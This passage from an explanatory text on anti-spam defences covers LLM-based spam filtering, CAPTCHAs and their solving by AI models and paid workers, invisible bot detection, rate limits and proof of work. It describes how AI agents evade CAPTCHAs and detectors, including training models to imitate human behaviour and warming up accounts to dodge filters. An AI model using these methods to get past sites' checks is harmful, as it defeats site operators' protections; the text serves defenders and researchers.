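Discourse made the change after finding Akismet's performance "quite uneven" for several months. On its own support forum it told the model to treat wildly off-topic posts as spam, and the new filter missed nothing in two days, according to Discourse's *AI powered Spam detection*. Two days is a short test, and the company was reporting on its own product.

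The low cost is easier to believe. Sonar, a software company with a Discourse forum, had a wave of spam that seemed to come from people, so CAPTCHAs didn't help, and blocking groups of internet addresses would have shut out real users. The company began running new users' posts through a language model, which cost 25 cents in its busiest month, according to its community manager in Discourse's *Sonar's 25-Cent Solution to Spam Detection* (2025). The manager called the results nearly perfect but gave no error rates. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), which tested models on videos, found that all of them were much cheaper than human reviewers and that small models were as accurate as their larger versions.

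The remaining human work costs far more than the model. If a moderator earns $20 an hour and spends 30 seconds on each comment, reading 10,000 comments would cost about $1,670. If the model handles the clear cases and the moderator reads only the most uncertain 5%, the reading costs about $83. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) tested ways of choosing which cases to send to humans, counting the costs of both human review and mistakes, and found that better estimates of the model's uncertainty reduced the total cost.

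There are good reasons to keep people involved in moderation. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation depends on context and intention, while a model is trained on past language that may not match how a community talks now. In *I was shocked to see this*, a user of a forum for the Rust programming language objected to a model silencing people when it could alert a moderator instead. Hiding the post but leaving the account alone until a person has reviewed the case would meet much of that objection.

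Some failures are ordinary technical faults. The food forum's owner had switched on the AI filter and was puzzled that such obvious spam got through. The filter's connection to the model wasn't working, so it hadn't checked anything.

Publishing the default instructions also lets spammers test their advertisements before posting them, much as Mullenweg's add-on did. A spammer can run the instructions on the same cheap model and rewrite an advertisement until it passes. Forum owners can add private rules, which make this testing less reliable. But an agent may not need to test at all. Discourse's default settings check only users with three posts or fewer, so an agent can leave four harmless replies and then post its advertisement unchecked.

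## CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle that tests the visitor, unlike a text filter, which checks the comment. Sites usually require one before accepting a comment or a new account. Over a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, according to Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) in *Robot Visions*.

### A test built on an unsolved problem

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", after Alan Turing's idea of judging a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation. *Re: CAPTCHAs* (Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues, 2010) gives the usual definition, which is that people must be able to solve the puzzle easily, and a computer must be able to create and mark it but not solve it. A program can mark a puzzle it couldn't solve because it starts from the answer. It picks some letters, stores them and distorts them into a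 picture.

Luis von Ahn, Manuel Blum, Nicholas Hopper and John Langford set out the theory behind CAPTCHAs in 2003. They proposed building the test on a problem that AI researchers had tried and failed to solve. Sites can use the test to tell people from programs until somebody writes a program that passes it. Such a program is an advance for AI researchers, but sites that relied on the test then need a new one.

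### Distorted text

Early CAPTCHAs showed warped letters and digits, often behind lines or specks. Software of the time had trouble finding where one warped letter ended and the next began. reCAPTCHA, a service that supplied puzzles to many sites, used this weakness by showing two words. It had the answer to one and used it to decide whether the visitor passed. The other was one that text-recognition software had trouble reading, so the visitor's answer helped to transcribe it.

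Spammers bought software to read the letters in CAPTCHAs. Motoyama and colleagues paid $540 for a forum-spamming program and found that its October 2008 version could read the standard puzzles of several major forum software packages. The forums changed their puzzles, and by 2010 the program could read those of only one. Another program read 30% of reCAPTCHA's puzzles from early 2008 and 18% of those from late 2009, while people managed 75% to 90%. A blogger reported this second program in December 2009, and by late January 2010 reCAPTCHA had changed its puzzles again.

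CAPTCHAs gave sites an unusual advantage because they left the harder job, recognition, to the spammer. A spam filter has to recognise whatever new messages spammers write, whereas a site using CAPTCHAs can create new puzzles for spammers to solve. Motoyama and colleagues supposed that software to solve a new puzzle costs $10,000 to write, and that workers would solve the same puzzle for $0.50 per thousand. The software would then have to give 20 million correct answers to pay for itself. At 30% accuracy that takes over 65 million attempts, and the site would probably change the puzzle long before then. Motoyama and colleagues allowed that a technical breakthrough could reverse the advantage.

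General-purpose AI models were the breakthrough in solving CAPTCHAs automatically, because nobody has to write a new program for each puzzle. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, and four of them read every distorted-text puzzle correctly.

Heavier distortion still defeats some models. *DarKnight* (2026) tested models on puzzles from the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers can't reach. Claude Opus 5 scored below 50%. On the most heavily protected set, which mixed text, arithmetic and Chinese characters, most general-purpose models scored between 22% and 46%, although several scored above 80% on a plainer set. A site that copied these puzzles would also lose human visitors. In the 2010 study, even workers who solved CAPTCHAs for a living typically got 57% of one Chinese video site's puzzles wrong, perhaps partly because they hadn't seen many of them.

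### Image grids

Sites then turned to photographs. In a typical reCAPTCHA, the visitor sees a grid of nine or sixteen squares and has to select every one that shows, say, a traffic light. Sivakorn and two colleagues wrote software in 2016 that solved 70.78% of these puzzles, and by 2024 another team had reported near-perfect results.

In September 2026 Sivakorn and Gottlieb showed that free software on an ordinary laptop could pass 92.6% of 500 live reCAPTCHA sessions. It was much less accurate on single puzzles, solving 58% of one kind and 43.5% of another. A session can include several puzzles because people make mistakes too. If one correct answer is enough and a program has an even chance on each puzzle, it will pass within four puzzles 94% of the time. A site can't easily remove the extra chances without shutting out people who get a puzzle wrong.

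Google now relies more on scoring visitors invisibly and shows picture puzzles mainly to those it finds suspicious. Sivakorn and Gottlieb argue that this makes the puzzles the weakest part of the system, since a suspicious-looking program can still get in by solving one.

### People paid to solve puzzles

A CAPTCHA can only show that some person solved it, and that person need not be the one who posts the comment. Spammers have long paid people to solve CAPTCHAs for them. Motoyama and colleagues bought answers from eight companies over about five months. The median answer took 14 seconds, and at seven of the eight companies 86% to 89% of answers were correct. Customers paid $1 to $20 per thousand answers.

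Advertised pay for solving CAPTCHAs fell from up to $10 per thousand in 2007 to $1.50 in mid-2008, $1 in mid-2009 and between $0.50 and $0.75 in 2010, as recruiters moved from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam. At 75 cents per thousand and 14 seconds each, a worker would earn about 19 cents an hour. Puzzles in a local language didn't reliably keep these workers out. Anderson (2010) noted in a post about the study that they even solved two in Klingon, the invented language from *Star Trek*.

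By 2023, workers earned $0.26 per thousand text puzzles and $1 per thousand image puzzles, according to *How Secure is Your Website?* (2023). Image grids therefore made solving more expensive. For a while, people were cheaper than AI. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 system that paid $0.024 per puzzle to use a commercial model and solved 60.7% of them, or about four cents per correct answer, while a worker received a tenth of a cent per image puzzle. Free software on a laptop costs almost nothing per puzzle, so it can undercut both.

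### A tax on low-value spam

Krebs on Security (2012), a blog about computer crime, concluded that CAPTCHAs would remain ineffective against comment spam as long as people would solve them for pennies a day. But this depends on what the spam earns. At $1 per thousand CAPTCHAs, a million attempts would cost $1,000 in solving alone. The campaign in the earlier example earned $0.0002 per attempt, so it would bring in only $200. A campaign that earns $0.02 per attempt would bring in $20,000.

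A CAPTCHA therefore adds a cost that discourages low-value abuse. *Economics of CAPTCHA* (2010), a blog post about a paper by Motoyama and colleagues, quotes their similar conclusion that a CAPTCHA "adds friction to the attacker's business model". CAPTCHAs remove the cheapest spam, which leaves less for slower and more expensive checks, such as human moderation.

A spammer's cost per comment depends on where the site puts the puzzle. If visitors solve one puzzle to register and a spammer posts five comments before the site bans the account, solving costs $0.0002 per comment, and the low-value campaign breaks even. An agent that keeps an account for months can spread the cost over hundreds of posts. The site could require another puzzle before every comment that contains a link, but honest members would have to solve those too.

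Better writing also makes CAPTCHAs less of a deterrent. In the earlier example, a language model raised the income per attempt to $0.005, five times the cost of solving a CAPTCHA. A CAPTCHA that made clumsy spam unprofitable would no longer stop fluent spam, even if solvers had become no better or cheaper.

### How AI agents score

Many newer CAPTCHAs are interactive. A visitor might slide a piece into a gap, turn a picture upright or click on icons in a given order. An agent has to understand the picture, plan its moves and position the cursor accurately. Tests since 2025 have measured how often agents succeed.

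| Test | Puzzles | Best general-purpose model | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open CaptchaWorld, 2025 | 20 types | OpenAI's o3, 40.0% | 93.3% |
| HLL, June 2026, answers only | 10 families | Claude Opus 4.6, 90.0% | – |
| HLL, June 2026, solving process also checked | 8 families | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 45.0% | – |
| CaptchaArena, September 2026 | 20 types | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 69.2% | 94.1% |
| TuringSpace, November 2026 | 125 spatial tasks | GPT-6 Astra, 74.1% | 94.1% |

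Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Open CaptchaWorld* that people outscored the best agent by more than 50 percentage points. Agents did better on the image grids in Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, which used Google's public reCAPTCHA demonstration. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of its trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. GPT-5 spent so long reconsidering its choices that many puzzles timed out. Roundtable builds systems for verifying that visitors are human, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs are weak.

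On HLL's clean web pages, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0% and the other seven models between 9.4% and 73.8%. Opus fell to 79.2% when the researchers surrounded the puzzles with distracting content, and to 62% on harder versions of five of the puzzle families. The largest drop came when a correct answer counted only if the agent's clicks and drags fitted the way the puzzle was meant to be solved. On the eight families that allowed this check, Opus fell from 88.0% to 23.8%. This suggests that a site can learn more from how a visitor solves a puzzle than from the answer. But Song and colleagues wrote their own rules for a valid process and did not try to reproduce a commercial system, so real sites might catch more agents or fewer.

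A model's score also depends heavily on the test. The *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 only 23.3% on Open CaptchaWorld and 2.8% on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. Some of the Next-Gen puzzles rely on animation or timed clicks, which an agent can miss if it sees the page as a series of still screenshots. One model's reported success rate on "CAPTCHAs" could therefore be anywhere from 2.8% to 90%.

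*CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan et al., 2026) compared people and models on 4,000 puzzles and found that the gap between them varied widely by puzzle type. People entered the correct total for a picture of several dice 83% of the time, while no model did better than 22.5%. When the task was to choose all the matching pictures in a grid, people scored only 65.5% and GPT-5.4 scored 64.0%. A site that still uses such a grid makes its visitors take a test that barely distinguishes them from programs.

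A spammer doesn't need a leading model to solve CAPTCHAs. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on CAPTCHAs, which raised its score from 11.4% to 71.7%, slightly above Gemini 3.5 Flash. In *MirrorCAPTCHA*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on puzzles modelled on those of 2,095 real websites. AI companies can train their own models to refuse CAPTCHAs, but they can't control a small model on someone else's computer.

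In *TuringSpace*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the newest models on 125 puzzles they had designed to be hard for AI. The puzzles are about three-dimensional space, and one involves moving a sofa around the corner of a corridor. GPT-6 Astra solved 74.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 65.3% and Gemini 4 Argon 57.9%. Astra reached 83.2% in a single run at its highest effort setting. Most of the three models' failures came from misreading the picture, particularly its depth, and none came from clicking in the wrong place.

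A gap of 20 points between people and the best model is too small to help a site much. If Astra gets a second puzzle after failing one, and the results are independent, it will pass 93% of the time, about as often as a person with one try. The site could instead require three correct answers. Astra solved all three versions of a task 58.4% of the time, and people did so 84.8% of the time. At those rates, the site would stop about 42% of Astra's attempts but also turn away about 15% of people.

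### What puzzles still do for a site

hCaptcha (2026), a company that sells CAPTCHAs, argues that they still work because they slow attacks down and make them more expensive. It discards or changes a puzzle when programs start to solve it more often, much as the forums did in 2008. It reports that attack volume often falls by 70% to 90% on sites that adopt its main paid product.

These are the company's own figures. The product also includes invisible checks, so the figures don't show how much the puzzles contributed. Some attackers may have moved to less protected sites, which would help hCaptcha's customers without reducing spam across the web.

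hCaptcha has a stronger argument about attackers who spread their requests over millions of internet addresses. Each address may make only one or a few abusive requests a day, so a site that watches for busy addresses will miss them. A puzzle adds to the cost of every request, however many addresses the attacker uses.

Inventing puzzles is also getting easier. Ding and colleagues had an AI coding agent write the program for each of their 125 tasks, and each program can generate as many new versions as a site needs. But an attacker can use the same programs to produce practice material. Training on their output raised a small model's score from 1.6% to 33.1%. So a puzzle maker should keep its generator private, but can still expect attackers to collect examples from the sites that use it.

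### The burden on people

CAPTCHAs also burden honest visitors. People took an average of 33 seconds on each TuringSpace task. For someone whose time is worth $20 an hour, that is about 18 cents, or 180 times the $0.001 that a spammer pays for a solve. This estimate is rough because most people don't put a price on half a minute, but some will leave rather than solve the puzzle. Motoyama and colleagues quote another team's warning that even fairly simple puzzles can drive away a "substantial number" of potential customers.

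Searles and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles. Solving times differed significantly between types, but the slowest puzzles weren't always the least liked, so a site can't judge how annoying a puzzle is from solving time alone. The researchers also found that people may behave differently when a puzzle interrupts a realistic task, such as opening an account, than when they have agreed just to solve puzzles.

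People solve CAPTCHAs faster with practice. In *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a study of reCAPTCHA in everyday use, people took 35% longer to tick the "I'm not a robot" box on their first attempt than on their tenth. Among the students in the study, first-years were the slowest and final-year students the fastest. Someone who rarely goes online is likely to find each puzzle harder than a regular visitor, and people paid to solve CAPTCHAs have more practice than either.

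The high human scores in the tests of agents are weak evidence of how well such visitors, for example an 80-year-old on a phone, would do. CaptchaArena's 94.1% came from two people, and TuringSpace's score came from three of its own researchers, who had no time limit.

CAPTCHAs can be hard for disabled people in ways that practice won't fix. Many sites offer blind visitors a spoken alternative to the pictures, but people who are also deaf can't use it. Sliders and jigsaws are difficult for people who can't control a mouse precisely. The move towards spatial puzzles may make this worse, because they require good eyesight and often careful dragging. A site that needs a CAPTCHA should at least offer another way in, such as a message to a moderator, and show the puzzle only where abuse would do serious harm.

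CAPTCHAs can also stop the wrong agents. TuringSpace had to allow for models that paused to ask whether they were permitted to solve the puzzle, and Gemini 4 Argon repeatedly refused in five of its attempts. A cautious shopping agent might stop in the same way, while a spammer's model trained to solve CAPTCHAs carries on. The shopping agent can ask its user to solve the puzzle, which takes half a minute, and the site loses nothing if the user is willing. An agent that runs overnight may have no user awake to ask, but its operator can still pay a stranger a tenth of a cent to solve it.

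## Invisible checks on the browser and its behaviour

Google shows picture puzzles mainly to visitors who already look suspicious, so it must judge them before showing a puzzle. An invisible check does this by examining the visitor's browser, account and behaviour in the background. It takes none of an honest visitor's time, and many people never learn that a site has checked them.

### From signals to a score

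Any web page can run a small program in the visitor's browser that reads its language, time zone, screen size, fonts and graphics hardware, a combination known as a browser fingerprint. The program can also look for signs of automation, such as the property `navigator.webdriver`, which is normally true only when software controls the browser. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) studied 10,000 popular sites. Of those they could scan, 34% looked up this property and about 46% looked up at least one clear sign of automation.

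Resemble AI's detector records pointer movements, scrolling, typing rhythm and click timing while the visitor uses the page, according to Rijo (2026) in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*. Turnstile, Cloudflare's invisible check, also considers the reputation of the visitor's internet address, as the technology site ITC.ua explains. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 draws on browsing history, according to Roundtable's *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet*.

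reCAPTCHA v3 interprets these signals for the site. Google's script collects them and gives the browser a token, which the browser submits with the comment. The site's server sends the token to Google and gets back a score from 0.0 to 1.0, where a higher score means the visitor is more likely to be a person. If the score is below the threshold, which is 0.5 by default, the site can reject the comment, ask for another proof of identity or hold the comment for a moderator. Turnstile returns a pass or a fail instead of a score.

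Google doesn't publish its formula, but signals could combine in the same way as words in a naive Bayes filter, with each one raising or lowering the odds that the visitor is a person. The final odds then become a score:

score = odds ÷ (1 + odds)

Suppose 80% of visitors to a comment form are people, so the starting odds that a visitor is a person are 4:1. One visitor's browser holds months of ordinary browsing history. If such a history is twice as common among people as among programs, the odds rise to 8:1 and the score is 0.89. Another visitor deletes all history after each session, so their browser looks like a program that has just started up. If an empty history is five times as common among programs as among people, the odds fall to 0.8:1 and the score to 0.44. Both visitors are people and behave the same way on the page, but the site would stop the one who deletes their history.

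A higher threshold blocks more programs but also more people. A blog can tolerate a higher threshold than a shop can, because a moderator can still approve a comment that scored badly.

### How many sites use them

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) searched the code of 350,174 landing pages for four well-known services and found at least one on 35,786 sites.

| Service | Sites | Share of sites with a service |
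|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 24,073 | 67% |
| reCAPTCHA v2, which can show picture puzzles | 8,908 | 25% |
| Turnstile | 1,642 | 5% |
| hCaptcha | 1,164 | 3% |

The true totals are higher, because sites often put these checks only on pages for signing up, logging in or paying. But the survey also could not detect whether a site that had installed reCAPTCHA v3 was ignoring the scores. Google has since moved both versions of reCAPTCHA into a product named Fraud Defense, but Ousat and colleagues report that the verification process is the same.

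Many sites have little working protection against bots. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten test bots to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let in all ten. Only 2.4% had full protection, according to Rijo (2026) in *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*. Letting a bot read a page isn't always a mistake, since most sites want search engines to find them.

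### Tests against AI agents

In October 2026 Proof of Human, a company formerly named Roundtable, published a benchmark of five detection systems, one of which it sells. It ran each of three AI agents and two scripted bots 20 times against each system. hCaptcha and Turnstile caught nearly all the scripted bots but few or none of the agents. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 caught most of the agents but missed one scripted bot entirely.

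A check that stops a capable agent may therefore let in a simple script. A site could run two checks together, but honest visitors would then have to pass both. Twenty runs per pairing can reveal differences this large, but not small ones. A system that misses a bot 20 times out of 20 could still plausibly catch up to 14% of that bot's visits in the long run.

Results like these also go out of date. *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*, an earlier test by the same company, Roundtable, ran 150 sessions against each of five systems, which caught between 33% and 87% of the bots. Roundtable's own product came first. A ChatGPT agent got past reCAPTCHA v3 in that test, but by October reCAPTCHA v3 was catching most agents. Google may have improved it, or the testers may have set up their agents differently. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because reCAPTCHA's scoring is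 opaque and, as Ousat and colleagues warn, can drift over time and vary between sites.

Resemble AI reported a wider gap on 29 October. It said that six widely used tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of disguised agents, while its own model caught at least 98.8%. But Rijo points out that the company did not disclose the number of visits or how often its model wrongly flags people as agents. The second omission is serious because a check that labelled every visitor an agent would catch every agent.

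Roundtable's *Invisible, continuous verification* does report both rates for the company's own product, Proof of Human, which it says catches 98.8% of agents and wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate users. Whether 0.2% is low enough depends on how many of a site's visitors are agents. Suppose a shop gets a million visits, 1,000 of them from agents. At these rates, the check would flag 988 agents and 1,998 people, so about two out of three flags would be wrong. If a blog receives a million comments and programs wrote 90% of them, the same check would flag 889,200 programs and only 200 people. A site can therefore trust a flag on its comment form much more than one on its front page.

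In *FP-Agent* (2026), university researchers Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria tested Cloudflare's free bot controls, which are separate from Turnstile. They switched on the settings for blocking AI bots and sent seven agents to their own website. Six completed every task. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

### How agents behave differently

Wang and colleagues designed that website to record how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. The seven agents and 56 students each booked a flight, shopped and replied to a forum thread. Browser fingerprints alone did not reliably show who was visiting. On a Mac, for instance, three of the agents had identical fingerprints.

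Behaviour distinguished the agents from the students far more clearly. Three agents, including ChatGPT Agent, pasted their text into the page. The agents that typed averaged less than a hundredth of a second between keys. The students typed much more slowly and less regularly, and often pressed one key before releasing the last. The agents' pointers jumped to each button without crossing the space in between, and their pages scrolled in sudden steps.

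The researchers trained a program on these records to identify each visitor as a human or one of the seven agents. They measured its performance by F1, a score that accounts for both missed and mistaken identifications, with 1 being perfect. The program scored 0.82 using browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 using behaviour alone. But when the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score using behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With both kinds of data, the score stayed above 0.93 in this test.

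Detection would be harder on a real site, where some visitors are agents that the detector has never seen. This program could choose only among known visitors. The program also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results with both kinds of data, and about three minutes with behaviour alone. A visitor who leaves a one-line comment may be gone by then.

Some clues vary between studies. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini agents that did move the mouse from one click to the next. It also found human-like movement in Skyvern, one of the agents whose pointer had jumped in Wang and colleagues' tests. A site that checked only for a missing pointer path would have caught Skyvern in one study and possibly missed it in the other.

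Pauses may be another clue. In *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026), agents typically waited 3.2 seconds between requests to the site, compared with 0.6 seconds for people and 0.4 for ordinary bots. An agent's model probably needs that time to choose the next step. Total visit length was less useful, at about 44 seconds for agents and 39 for people.

Four detection programs in that study correctly identified all 24 human visits in the test, though these came from only four people. The programs made mistakes only in telling bots from agents, and some of the bots were posing as agents. Such mistakes are a problem for a shop that wants to admit shopping agents and keep abusive bots out.

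### When the differences disappear

Wang and colleagues expect that the gap between how agents and people type and scroll may narrow. In *Process Matters More Than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) studied how much of the gap would remain if agents deliberately imitated people. Three of the four researchers work for Proof of Human, so they have an interest in showing that behaviour reliably distinguishes people from machines.

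Researchers gave 97 people and three AI models the same 30 short tasks, a set called CogCAPTCHA30. Most came from psychology experiments, such as repeating a sequence of blocks or choosing cards from decks with different risks. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each did the full set 50 times. On 13 of the tasks, the models' results were statistically indistinguishable from people's.

The researchers then trained programs to tell the two groups apart and measured them by AUC, the probability that a program rates a randomly chosen person as more human than a randomly chosen agent. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the 13 matched tasks, a program given only the results had an average AUC of 0.55, while one given data on how each participant had worked reached 0.88. In image-grid CAPTCHAs, for example, people and agents were equally successful but clicked on the squares in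 different patterns. A program with an AUC of 0.88 still makes a fair number of mistakes, so a site would be unwise to block someone based on one such task.

For three of the tasks, the researchers also trained models to behave more like people, and counted how often a detector accepted them as human:

| Model and test | Runs accepted as human |
|---|---|
| Leading models without special training | 20% or less |
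| Models trained to copy people's choices | 42% |
| Models also trained on the features the detector measures | 66% |
| The same training, but the detector measures other features of the task | 39% |
| The same training, but on a different task | 20% |

The difference between people and agents therefore shrinks most when an abuser knows exactly what a site measures and can train an agent on it. The largest model in this group passed 90.5% of the time. The advantage from training mostly disappears when the task changes, so sites have a reason to keep their measurements private and replace them regularly. But these were text versions of laboratory tasks, so they don't show how well a model could imitate ordinary typing and scrolling. Using such tasks on a site would also interrupt visitors for up to a minute, so the check would no longer be invisible.

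Ousat and colleagues found a more general weakness in the checks already in wide use, which reward signs of trust that abusers can also obtain.

### Tracking, accounts and honest automation

A check can't recognise a visitor's ordinary habits unless somebody has recorded them. This gives the companies that run the checks a reason to track people across sites, and puts those who avoid tracking at a disadvantage. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at the security-training organisation SANS.edu, chose Turnstile for a website partly because it seemed to raise fewer privacy issues than reCAPTCHA. Ullrich received only a few complaints about false positives, though blocked visitors seldom complain.

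In Ousat and colleagues' tests, Google's reCAPTCHA also relied heavily on whether a visitor had a long-used Google account. This favours people who have been signed in to Google for years over those who have just opened their first account or use another company's services. It also gives Google some influence over who can comment on sites it doesn't own. Someone who loses an old account could start to look suspicious on thousands of those sites.

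Behavioural checks can penalise people who use a computer in unusual ways. A blind person who navigates by keyboard may never move the mouse, and dictation software can enter a whole sentence at once, much like an agent that pastes its text. Wang and colleagues compared their agents only with undergraduates, so their near-perfect scores are little evidence of how these people would fare.

Sites also block legitimate programs. Gundelach and colleagues visited the home pages of 10,000 popular sites with four automated browser set-ups like those researchers use to study privacy and security. Sites blocked 15.2% of visits from a version of Chromium that runs without a visible window, and between 6.8% and 7.2% of visits from each of the other three. The researchers attributed 82% of the blocks to bot detection. Every visitor in the study was a program, so these rates don't show how often sites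 block people, although Osmonbekov cited them as evidence that bot detection wrongly flags real traffic.

The blocks also distort research. Among sites on Cloudflare's network, 37% blocked at least one of the four browsers, compared with 5.1% of sites on Google's. A privacy survey that drops the sites it can't open, without reporting it, will therefore underrepresent Cloudflare's customers. Gundelach and colleagues found that 83% of 81 earlier measurement papers did not report how many sites had blocked access.

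A site that blocks an abusive agent based on its fingerprint or typing rhythm will also block the same agent when it tries to buy groceries. hCaptcha argues that legitimate agents should clearly identify themselves and complains that some agent companies try to avoid detection in the same ways criminals do. Signed requests would let an agent prove its identity, but it has little reason to sign if it expects the site to block it.

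## Rate limits and proof of work

A site can limit the harm a visitor does without knowing whether the visitor is a person. A rate limit caps how many actions a visitor can take in a given time, and proof of work makes each visitor's computer finish a small calculation before the site accepts a request. Both treat people and programs alike, so the operator of a well-behaved shopping agent has no reason to disguise it as a person.

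### The token bucket

A common way to set a rate limit is the token bucket. Suppose a forum gives each account an imaginary bucket that holds up to five tokens and gains one a minute. Whenever the account tries to post, the forum's software takes these steps:

1. It works out how much time has passed since it last updated the bucket and adds one token for each minute, up to the maximum of five.
2. If the bucket holds at least one token, it removes one and accepts the post.
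3. If the bucket is empty, it rejects the post or delays it until the next token arrives.

The software has to store only two numbers for each account, the token count and the time of the last update. If the bucket holds B tokens and gains r tokens a minute, the most an account can post in t minutes is

maximum posts = B + r × t

which comes to 5 + 1 × 60 = 65 posts in the first hour. The size of the bucket decides how large a burst the site accepts, and the refill rate decides the long-run pace. A research agent that makes 20 searches to answer one question needs a large bucket but not a fast refill. A crawler that keeps up the same pace all day would soon run out of tokens.

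Few people would notice a limit of 65 posts an hour. But a spammer with a thousand accounts can make 65,000 posts an hour, and if registering takes one picture CAPTCHA at a tenth of a cent, CAPTCHA solving for a thousand accounts costs $1. If the limit were cut to a tenth, the spammer could post just as much by opening ten times as many accounts, for $10. How well a rate limit works therefore depends on how expensive it is to get more of whatever it applies to, in this case accounts.

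### What to count

| What the site counts | How a spammer gets more | Who else the limit affects |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | Rents or hijacks other people's connections | Everyone who shares the address |
| Account | Registers again | Few people, since most need only one account |
| Payment card | Uses stolen cards or extra card numbers | People who have no card or won't give its number |
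| Verified person | Buys or borrows other people's credentials | People who can't or won't take the check |
| All newcomers together | Cannot get more | Every genuine newcomer during a flood |

A payment card is harder to replace than an account because a bank has to issue it. If the thousand accounts used one card and the site gave that card a single bucket, they could make only 65 posts an hour between them. A limit per card suits a shop, which asks for a card anyway, but few readers of a blog would hand over a card number to leave a comment. A limit per verified person works the same way, provided the site has some defence against a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many people.

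The limit in the last row doesn't require telling newcomers apart. If a forum accepts at most 200 posts an hour from all new accounts combined, a spammer with a million accounts still can't get more than 200 through. But the limit can also shut out genuine newcomers. Suppose they write 100 posts an hour and a spammer sends another 9,900. If every post has the same chance, the forum accepts 2% of them, or 198 spam posts and two genuine ones. Someone could therefore flood the forum just to keep newcomers out.

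The cap is more useful if moderators read what it lets through. At 30 seconds a post, 200 posts take 100 minutes to read, so two moderators could keep up, and a flood of posts wouldn't add to their work. They would catch most of the spam, but 98 of the 100 genuine posts would still have to wait. The cap also covers only new accounts, so it wouldn't stop an agent that had spent weeks posting harmless comments.

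### Why network addresses make poor keys

Every request arrives with a network address, so a site can count requests from each address without asking anyone to register. But many people can share one address, perhaps thousands on a mobile network. Agents that run on a company's servers may share addresses too, so a limit meant for one visitor could lock out many people's shopping agents at once.

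Crawlers can spread their requests over many addresses, which makes them harder to block. Duke University Libraries used to block troublesome addresses singly or in groups, but this no longer worked once bots began sending requests from thousands of addresses while posing as ordinary browsers. People normally send the library's book catalogue about one request a second. When the catalogue stopped working, it was receiving over 40 a second.

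If 4,000 addresses shared those 40 requests a second equally, each would send one every 100 seconds. A limit of one request a minute per address would let all of the bots' requests through and block a student who looked at two books within a minute.

A site can apply one rate limit to a whole group of neighbouring addresses, known as a subnet. Lyrasis, a library non-profit, reports that sites often set limits this way, but warns that when a site blocks one group, many harvesters start new bots in another. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes a method that arranges addresses in a hierarchy of groups. The method grew out of problems at the Community Science Institute in Ithaca, New York, which publishes regional water-quality data. Requests came from all over the world, and bots probably made 80% to 95% of them. The institute was happy to share its data,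 but the bots were slowing the site down for people.

Restricting a larger group of visitors stops more bots but also affects more legitimate users. The administrators of Pagure, a code-hosting site run by the Fedora Linux project, blocked all of Brazil after other measures failed, according to Slashdot.

Blocking addresses is especially awkward when bots send their requests through hacked home computers and even televisions, because the requests then come from an ordinary household's address. A site that blocks the address also blocks the people who live there, who probably don't know about the bot. The internet provider may later give the address to another customer, who will then be blocked too.

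### Paying with computation

Proof of work began as a way to discourage junk email by requiring computation rather than payment. In *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, Dwork and Naor (1992) wrote that one of them had returned from a short holiday to 241 messages. They proposed that the sender's computer solve a puzzle for each message, which would take perhaps ten seconds, while the recipient's computer could check the answer in a hundredth of a second. Someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but a sender with a million messages would need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days on one machine.

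The puzzle has to be moderately hard to solve and easy to check, and solving many at once must not reduce the work per puzzle. One of Dwork and Naor's examples was to find a square root in arithmetic modulo a large prime number, where numbers wrap around after reaching the prime. Finding the root takes many multiplications, but the recipient can check it with one, by squaring the answer. They also let recipients keep a list of frequent correspondents who didn't have to solve anything, and let senders of legitimate bulk mail pay a fee to a central authority that knew a shortcut.

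Adam Back proposed a simpler scheme, Hashcash, in 1997 without knowing about the earlier work. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string of digits that changes unpredictably if the text changes at all. The sender takes a text containing the recipient's address and the date, adds a number, and computes the hash. If the hash doesn't begin with enough zeros, the sender tries another number. No method is known to be faster than trial and error, but the recipient can check the answer by computing one hash.

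With hexadecimal digits, which have 16 possible values, the average number of attempts for d leading zeros is

W = 16^d

Finding a hash that starts with four hexadecimal zeros takes about 65,536 attempts, and requiring a fifth zero makes the puzzle 16 times harder. Including the recipient's address in the hashed text stops the sender from using one solution for many recipients. Each recipient also keeps a record of used solutions and rejects repeats, as Back (2002) explained in *Hashcash*.

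### Laurie and Clayton's calculation

The scheme requires someone to choose how hard the puzzle is. In *“Proof-of-Work” Proves Not to Work*, Laurie and Clayton (2004) looked for a difficulty that would stop spammers but spare ordinary senders.

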